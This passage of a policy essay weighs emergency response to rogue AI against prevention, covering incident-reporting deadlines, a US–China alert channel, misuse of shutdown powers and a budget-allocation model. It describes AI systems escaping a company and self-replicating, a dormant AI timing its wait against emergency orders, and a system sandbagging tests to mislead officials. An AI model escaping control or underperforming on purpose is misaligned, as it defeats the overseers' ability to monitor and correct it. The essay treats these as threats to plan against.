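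All these deadlines are short enough for an AI that replicates slowly. The five-day deadline is risky for one whose copies double daily, and it may be the one that applies, since a model copying itself out of a company looks more like a security breach than like damage to a power grid. California's 24-hour deadline might not apply to a quiet escape, because an agent that only rents servers may not put anyone in imminent danger. No deadline would help against an agent that was about to release a pathogen.

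A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's announcement of its part in the Hugging Face attack would have met any of these deadlines, but it came more than three weeks after the June alarm. A reporting rule would have made more difference in the Medicare case, where the Australian government would have learned of the incident at least a week sooner under a 72-hour deadline.

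These rules apply to developers, so they don't cover agents running on public models. An emergency plan should therefore also give server companies and victims somewhere to report, since they may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did.

Someone in government also has to read the report promptly and be able to act on it. A 24-hour filing deadline does not help if the report then sits unread until Monday.

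### The channel between the United States and China

The Robot Insurgency players wanted a back channel to China to have been in place before the crisis began. A year later, after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced that they had agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements.

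In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel on November 12 as still under development.

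Trump and Xi met again in China that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement might make an AI incident less likely to start a war by mistake, but it wouldn't help anyone find an escaped model.

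Lee and Hedlin think the more basic problem is that companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information the channel would carry. For example, a US president couldn't warn Beijing about an escaped AI system if nobody had reported the escape to the White House.

Each side would also have to believe the other. If Chinese officials called Washington during a cyberattack and said that a rogue AI was responsible, American officials might doubt them, because China might say the same if it had launched the attack itself. The warning would be more convincing with evidence that American investigators could check, such as server logs or a copy of the agent's instructions, but governments may hesitate to share files that reveal weaknesses in their networks. The two sides could agree now on what evidence a warning should include.

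The British policy institute Chatham House (2026) argued in March that global AI governance might advance rapidly only after a crisis made inaction too damaging, and that such a crisis could create a brief opportunity. The September agreement, which came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, may be an example, though the two governments had other reasons to talk. If Chatham House is right, officials should have draft agreements ready before a crisis, since there may not be time to write them afterward.

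### Abuse, false alarms and complacency

A government with the power to shut down AI systems and networks could misuse that power. It might declare an AI emergency to silence critics before an election, or to seize a company that displeased it. Players in two of the Robot Insurgency runs raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of connected products. A rogue AI that got control of the switches could also use them against the people responding to it.

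This danger exists even without a plan, because frightened officials would still act, probably under whatever broad powers they could find. A law written before an emergency can list the permitted measures, require approval from a court or parliament after a few days, and make officials publish their reasons afterwards. The powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes are fairly specific, and a parliament could narrow them further.

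Some safeguards would make containment harder, however. If an emergency order expires on a published date, a dormant AI can learn how long it has to wait. Parliament could let the order expire unless officials renew it, and allow more than one renewal, so that the AI could not be sure when the order would end, but citizens could not be sure either, which is a real drawback.

False alarms are a harder problem, because even a good plan will produce some. In the earlier example, officials should shut down the network whenever they are more than 25% sure that the alarm is real. If they were always just over 25% sure, almost three out of four shutdowns would be mistakes. The policy would still be worthwhile on average, but few governments would survive a second $10 billion mistake, and the public might ignore the next order.

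The best response to an uncertain alarm is to start with reversible measures that cause little disruption, and to check the alarm while they are in place. If pausing a few thousand accounts for six hours raises officials' confidence that the threat is real from 10% to 60%, or lowers it to 1%, they may never have to order a national shutdown on weak evidence. This approach fails when the threat moves faster than officials can check it. For those cases a plan can rely on automatic circuit breakers, but only where an unnecessary cut-off would do little harm.

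The third worry is that a plan could make people careless about prevention. Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than one would ideally want. He was describing a political reality in Britain, but a company might take his words as permission to run more risks. Suppose prevention has a 10% chance of failing and response then fails half the time, so the chance of an uncontained incident is 5%. If a new plan cuts the failure rate of response to 40% but makes companies careless enough that prevention fails 12.5% of the time, the chance is still 5%.

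Nobody has measured whether emergency plans for AI have this effect. Governments could guard against it by adopting the plans without relaxing safety rules. The exercises may even have the opposite effect, since the Robot Insurgency players came away worried about how little they could do.

Officials can also become complacent about the plan itself. Britain prepared for the Second World War with a War Book, which set out what each part of government should do when war came. Mason's *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* argues that the 1939 edition would have been impossible to write or carry out without existing emergency powers and earlier editions going back to 1911. It also cites the memoirs of a civil servant on the committee responsible for the War Book, which describe an assumption that officials who had never seen the book could simply "activate" it.

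An AI plan that sits in a secure folder could fail for the same reason, and would soon be out of date because models change so fast. Wasil and colleagues recommend that officials hold regular drills and revise the plan after each one. A useful drill would start without warning on a weekend and measure how long it took to reach the person who can order a shutdown. If that took nine hours, the government would learn that its plan is too slow for anything that doubles in a day, and could fix it before a real emergency.

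## Dividing effort between prevention and response

Emergency drills compete for money and attention with secure data centres, hardened power stations and treaty negotiations. A government with a limited budget has to choose how much to spend on preventing a rogue AI from emerging and how much on preparing to contain one. The right split depends on which kind of rogue AI emerges, which nobody will know when setting the budget.

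### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a threat has to get through before it can wipe out humanity. Prevention comes first, and c is the chance that it fails and a catastrophe begins. Response comes next, and g is the chance that it fails to keep the catastrophe from becoming global. Finally, e is the chance that resilience fails, so that nobody survives or the survivors never recover. The risk of extinction is

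c × g × e

If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 20%, the risk is 1%. Halving any of the three lowers it to 0.5%. Taking five percentage points off c also halves the risk, but taking them off g only lowers it to 0.9%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise defenders to ask which chance they can halve the most times with the money they have.

The first improvements to any layer tend to be the cheapest, so a large budget should usually cover all three, except when a layer can hardly be improved. For example, a large asteroid impact is almost certain to become a global catastrophe, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on responding to the impact and would fund asteroid deflection and secure food supplies instead.

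Their example of a rogue AI is one that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They expect the damage to grow enormously in one or a few steps, which would leave few chances to respond, although blocking even one step would achieve a great deal. But they allow that it might instead build up through many quick steps, as in an epidemic, which would give defenders more chances. Money for response would be very valuable in a case like the epidemic but wasted in one like the asteroid.

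### How likely a response window has to be

A small model can show how this uncertainty affects the split. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Defenders have a fixed budget, and spend x on prevention and y on response. With probability p, the threat leaves them a response window. Otherwise response is useless and only prevention can help. The remaining risk, as a share of what it would be if nobody spent anything, is

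exp(−ax) × [p × exp(−by) + 1 − p]

Here exp(−ax) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ax. It starts at 1 and shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of money spent. The numbers a and b measure how effective a unit of prevention and a unit of response are.

Let q be the share of the remaining risk that comes from threats with a window:

q = p × exp(−by) / [p × exp(−by) + 1 − p]

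A little extra prevention cuts the whole risk at a rate of a. The same money spent on response cuts only the part with a window, so it cuts the whole risk at a rate of b × q. Before anyone has spent anything on response, q equals p. The first unit of response is therefore worth buying only if

p × b > a

As defenders spend more on response, they remove the threats that response can deal with, and q falls. They should stop when b × q has fallen to a, which happens when

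y = (1/b) × ln[p × (b − a) / (a × (1 − p))]

If a = 0.1, b = 0.3 and the budget is 10, each unit of prevention cuts the whole risk by about 10%, and each unit of response cuts the part with a window by about 26%. Response is worth funding only if p is above one-third.

| Chance of a window (p) | Best amount for response | Best amount for prevention | Risk left by the best split | Risk left by prevention alone | Risk left by response alone |
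|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 22% | 37% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 35% | 37% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 37% | 37% | 71% |

When p is 0.5, spending everything on prevention is almost as good as the best split, while spending everything on response is much worse. When p is 0.8, neglecting response is the more serious mistake.

The formula for y does not include the size of the budget. A government with a budget of 20 and a p of 0.8 should still spend 6.9 on response and the rest on prevention. At that level of response spending, two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from threats that response can't stop. A government with a budget of only 5 should spend all of it on response.

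Prevention has an advantage because it works whether or not there is a window. If a unit of effort on response achieved no more than a unit on prevention, so that b equalled a, no effort should go to response unless a window were certain. Setting b three times as high as a assumes that response is much easier to improve. This is plausible while so few people have worked on it, but b may be far lower against an AI that has already spread worldwide, given how weak Vermeer found the last resorts to be.

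Much of the dispute between the camps is about these numbers. Scher and colleagues think p is close to zero for a superintelligence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on AI to achieve little, which means a low value of a.

### Where the model is too simple

The model has no resilience layer, treats every failure as equally bad and assumes that defenders make one decision about one threat. It also assumes that each unit of money achieves the same proportional reduction as the last. This last assumption matters most when p is 0.3, where the model allocates no money to response. The first steps in response can be very cheap, such as writing down who may order a shutdown and testing the phone numbers. If the first unit of response were three times as effective as in the example, p × b would be 0.27 and that unit would be well worth buying.

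A more important simplification is the assumption that prevention works equally well against threats with and without a window. Some threats can no longer be prevented. A treaty that stopped the training of stronger systems would do little about modest replicators running on models whose weights are already public.

At the opposite extreme, prevention might stop only the threats that leave no window, and response only those that do. The remaining risk would then be

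p × exp(−by) + (1 − p) × exp(−ax)

With the same numbers, the best amount for response rises from nothing to about 3.1 when p is 0.3, and from 2.3 to about 5.3 when p is 0.5. A government therefore has to consider both how likely a window is and whether its prevention measures would stop the threats that response could handle anyway.

### Measures that help with both

Some measures serve both prevention and response. Securing a model's weights is mainly prevention, but if the model goes rogue inside the company, good security also keeps every copy on machines that the company can switch off. Tracking AI chips could help inspectors enforce a treaty and help investigators find the hardware that a rogue agent is using.

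A measure like this can be worth buying even if it is second best at both jobs. Suppose it is 20% less effective than ordinary prevention, at 0.08 instead of 0.1, and only a third as effective as ordinary response, at 0.1 instead of 0.3. At the best split, q is one-third, so the measure cuts the whole risk at a rate of

0.08 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.113

Both kinds of specialised spending reduce it at a rate of only 0.1. A government that judged the measure only as prevention would reject it.

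Hardening works differently because it can turn a threat without a usable window into one with a window. If it raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 while spending on response stays at 2.3, the remaining risk falls by about 7%. Without any spending on response, the longer window would make no difference because nobody would be ready to use it. Hardening can also stop some attacks outright, so it has some value without a response plan, but it is worth more with one.

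Measures can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such interactions. They give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the disease but might also slow research on a treatment. Similarly, shutting down cloud services in response to a rogue AI could do harm if researchers needed those services to make the next model safer.

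### What invasive species show about budgets

Governments have long had to divide money between prevention and response, and economists have studied this problem closely in invasive species. Zebra mussels, for example, are shellfish from Eurasia that clog the water pipes of North American power plants. Boats carry them from lake to lake, so inspecting boats is a form of prevention. Once the mussels are established, a plant can poison the ones in its own pipes, which economists call control, but in 2002 nobody could clear them from a whole lake.

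Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002), in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*, worked out how much prevention was worth. Their rule is that society should pay for it as long as the cost is no more than

Δ × (W₀ − W₁)

where Δ is the reduction in the chance of invasion, W₀ is the future value of an uninvaded lake and W₁ is that of an invaded one. After seven years, 56% of 95 Michigan lakes at risk were still free of mussels, which implies a chance of invasion of about 0.7% a month. For one lake with a power plant, cutting that chance by a tenth was worth up to $324,000 a year. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave the states $825,000 to manage every aquatic invader in every lake.

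Leung and colleagues concluded that the country was spending too little on prevention. Their figure is only an upper limit on what society should pay for it. They had no data on what prevention measures cost or achieved, though they thought a staffed inspection station would probably cost less than that limit.

They also found that the best policy depends on how far ahead people plan. In a hypothetical lake, prevention was a good investment over 25 years, but over five years the best choice was to spend nothing on prevention or control. An official who expects to leave office in a few years has a similar reason to neglect both kinds of defence against rogue AI.

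In *Take a risk*, Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues (2007) simulated managers who differed only in how much they disliked uncertainty. Risk-averse managers spent less on prevention and more on control than managers who cared only about the average outcome. As a result, the yearly probability of invasion was 40% higher with moderately risk-averse managers and 115% higher with highly risk-averse ones.

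These managers prefer control because it removes mussels that are known to be there. Mussels may still arrive despite prevention, and if they don't, the manager never learns whether prevention kept them out. When the mussels multiplied faster, serious damage became more certain, so even cautious managers invested more in prevention and the difference between them and neutral managers narrowed.

The results come from a model of a hypothetical lake, not from observing real managers. Finnoff and colleagues varied the main assumptions from a tenth to three and a half times their original values, and cautious managers still chose too little prevention on average.

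Only part of this carries over to rogue AI. Officials will find it just as hard to prove that money for prevention stopped something. But poisoning mussels is a tested method, and nobody has yet had to remove a hostile AI from the world's computers, so response is not the safe choice that control is in the simulation. At worst, the mussels halve the plant's production, whereas a rogue AI might kill everyone, and officials who dread that outcome might lean towards prevention.

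The best split can also be extreme or change over time. Olson and Roy, in *On Prevention and Control of an Uncertain Biological Invasion*, study when it is best to rely entirely on prevention or entirely on control. Kim, Lubowski and colleagues, in *Prevention or control*, found that, up to a threshold, managers should spend a larger share on keeping a species out before it is first discovered than afterwards. A government might likewise shift money towards response after the first outbreak of replicating agents, though it would still need to prevent more capable ones from appearing.

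### When response weakens the will to prevent

If an emergency plan made people careless about prevention, economists would call it moral hazard, which means taking more risk when protected from the consequences. Nobody has measured this effect for AI.

The closest parallel is again the zebra mussel simulation, in which managers used a lot of control and no prevention when control was cheap. Cheap control that works is a good reason to spend less on prevention. But managers also gave up prevention when control worked very badly, because they had to spend so much on fighting the mussels already in the lake. A government dealing with a long outbreak of rogue agents could likewise have no staff or money left to supervise new models.

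Overestimating how well response works would be more dangerous than correctly believing that it works. Suppose officials think b is 0.3 and p is 0.8, so they spend 6.9 units on response. If b is really 0.05, the remaining risk is 56%, compared with 37% if they had spent everything on prevention. Realistic exercises could expose such a mistake before an emergency, but that would help only if officials were willing to cut a programme that failed the exercises.

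The model also gives a rough idea of how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of a response programme. When p is 0.8, the best split remains better than prevention alone unless carelessness raises prevention's chance of failure by more than 67%. When p is 0.5, a 6% increase is enough. Moral hazard is therefore a strong objection to diverting money from prevention when a window is only moderately likely, but a much weaker one when most threats leave a window.

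### Incidents that make prevention possible

A response that works may instead lead to stronger prevention, because people who have survived an incident may demand it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper on AI crises (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), gives several precedents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers and demand payment, led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities.

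This gives response a benefit that the allocation model leaves out. If the chance of a later catastrophe is 20% without a treaty and 5% with one, a contained incident with a 50% chance of producing the treaty lowers the later risk to 12.5%. But this benefit depends on the incident becoming public. A company that quietly removes an escaped model protects people from that model but gives no one else a reason to act.

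Wilkinson and colleagues think the policy that follows a crisis depends on whether people see the incident as a shared threat, whether somebody's authority to act is accepted, whether institutions for cooperation already exist and whether the main countries and companies have compatible goals. They do not claim that crises are desirable, and they cite countries' disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. Besides preparing draft agreements, they want governments to decide beforehand which AI risks are unacceptable and to give their AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis.

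An incident can also weaken defences against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. An attack on another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off. A second rogue AI could meet similarly weakened defences if it appeared while a country was still restoring its networks after the first.

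Letting incidents happen in the hope that they lead to better laws would be reckless. Nobody can choose which threat comes first, and a threat that left no time to respond would also leave no later chance to improve prevention.

### Learning which threat is real

Better information about p would help defenders avoid the worst mistakes. Suppose they think p is either 0.8 or 0.3, with equal chances. If they must commit the whole budget now, they should use the average, 0.55, and spend about 3 units on response, which leaves a risk of about 33%. If they could find out the true value first, they would choose the best split for it, and the risk would average about 29%. Finding out would be worth up to 1.3 units, or 13% of the budget.

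Prevention should get at least 3.1 units under either value of p, so they could spend that much immediately and decide about the other 6.9 later. Finnoff and colleagues similarly expect better forecasts of invasions to help even managers who dislike uncertainty.

Researchers can study some of the relevant facts in advance by testing how quickly agents spread in realistic networks, how long security teams take to find them, and whether response plans work in surprise drills. Each result would improve the estimates of p and b. It would be harder to learn whether the first superintelligence will be far ahead of its rivals, and people may find out only when it exists.

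The evidence could also be misleading. If a capable system deliberately performs badly on tests, officials may conclude they have plenty of time and move money from prevention to response, which would benefit the system.

Waiting also carries risk, especially for measures that take a long time. A company can revoke an agent's credentials in seconds, and a government might write a basic emergency plan in months, but negotiating a treaty or rebuilding the security of a large data centre could take years. Defenders who postpone these slower measures until they are sure they need them may be unable to finish in time, however much they spend.

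### Priorities set by expert panels and strategists

Two recent RAND projects show how people choose priorities when they can't measure any of these numbers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In this one, 24 American experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

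The experts were not optimistic about most of the measures, and they grew more doubtful about feasibility as the study went on. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

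This ranking combines how desirable a measure is with how feasible it is, so a low rating doesn't mean a measure would fail if a government adopted it. For example, a strict rule that would cut the risk by 90% but has a 5% chance of becoming law would cut it by 4.5% on average. A disclosure programme that would cut the risk by only 10% but has an 80% chance of adoption would cut it by 8% on average. If an incident raised the strict rule's chance from 5% to 30%, its average benefit would rise to 27% and it would rank above the disclosure programme.

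The panel met in January and February 2025, before the incidents of 2026, so its judgements of what is feasible may be out of date. It expected progress to come from companies and states, and the later voluntary White House accord and the reporting laws in California and New York fit that expectation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a newer Delphi study with 272 experts, ranked risks instead of policies. Its panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue.

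The RAND study is less helpful for dividing a budget between prevention and response, because it is about how to make developers reduce the chance of catastrophe. But its top category serves both purposes. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours to protect researchers from being sued or prosecuted for their work on AI risks. These researchers could find a dangerous flaw before a model's release, or report signs of a rogue agent afterwards.

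The second project puts resilience and countermeasures first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that countries will race towards AGI because they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. They draw on the Cold War, when submarines that could survive a nuclear attack gave each superpower less reason to strike first. To reduce the incentive to race in a similar way, they want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down.

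An alternative is to deter countries from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage their projects, a proposal known as MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons, and neither would reliably know when its rival had gone far enough to justify an attack.

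Rideout concerns conflict between countries, not rogue AI. Resilient infrastructure would help against both, and a country that feared its rivals less might spend longer testing its own models. But a strategy that doesn't slow AI development does little to lower the chance that somebody builds a rogue system. Under the allocation model, it is a reasonable bet only if most threats leave time to respond.

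Resilience may be the easiest of these priorities to win support for. In a third RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that accidents are inevitable when companies connect unpredictable AI agents to complicated systems. He wants countries to compete on their gains from AI minus the damage. A country that gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $60 billion to accidents does worse than one that gains $80 billion and loses $20 billion, even if the first has better models. As with hardening, governments could agree to spend on recovery without believing that rogue AI is likely. However, Jackson's main scenarios fall between abundance and extinction, and his comparison of gains and losses doesn't apply to accidents that a country wouldn't survive.
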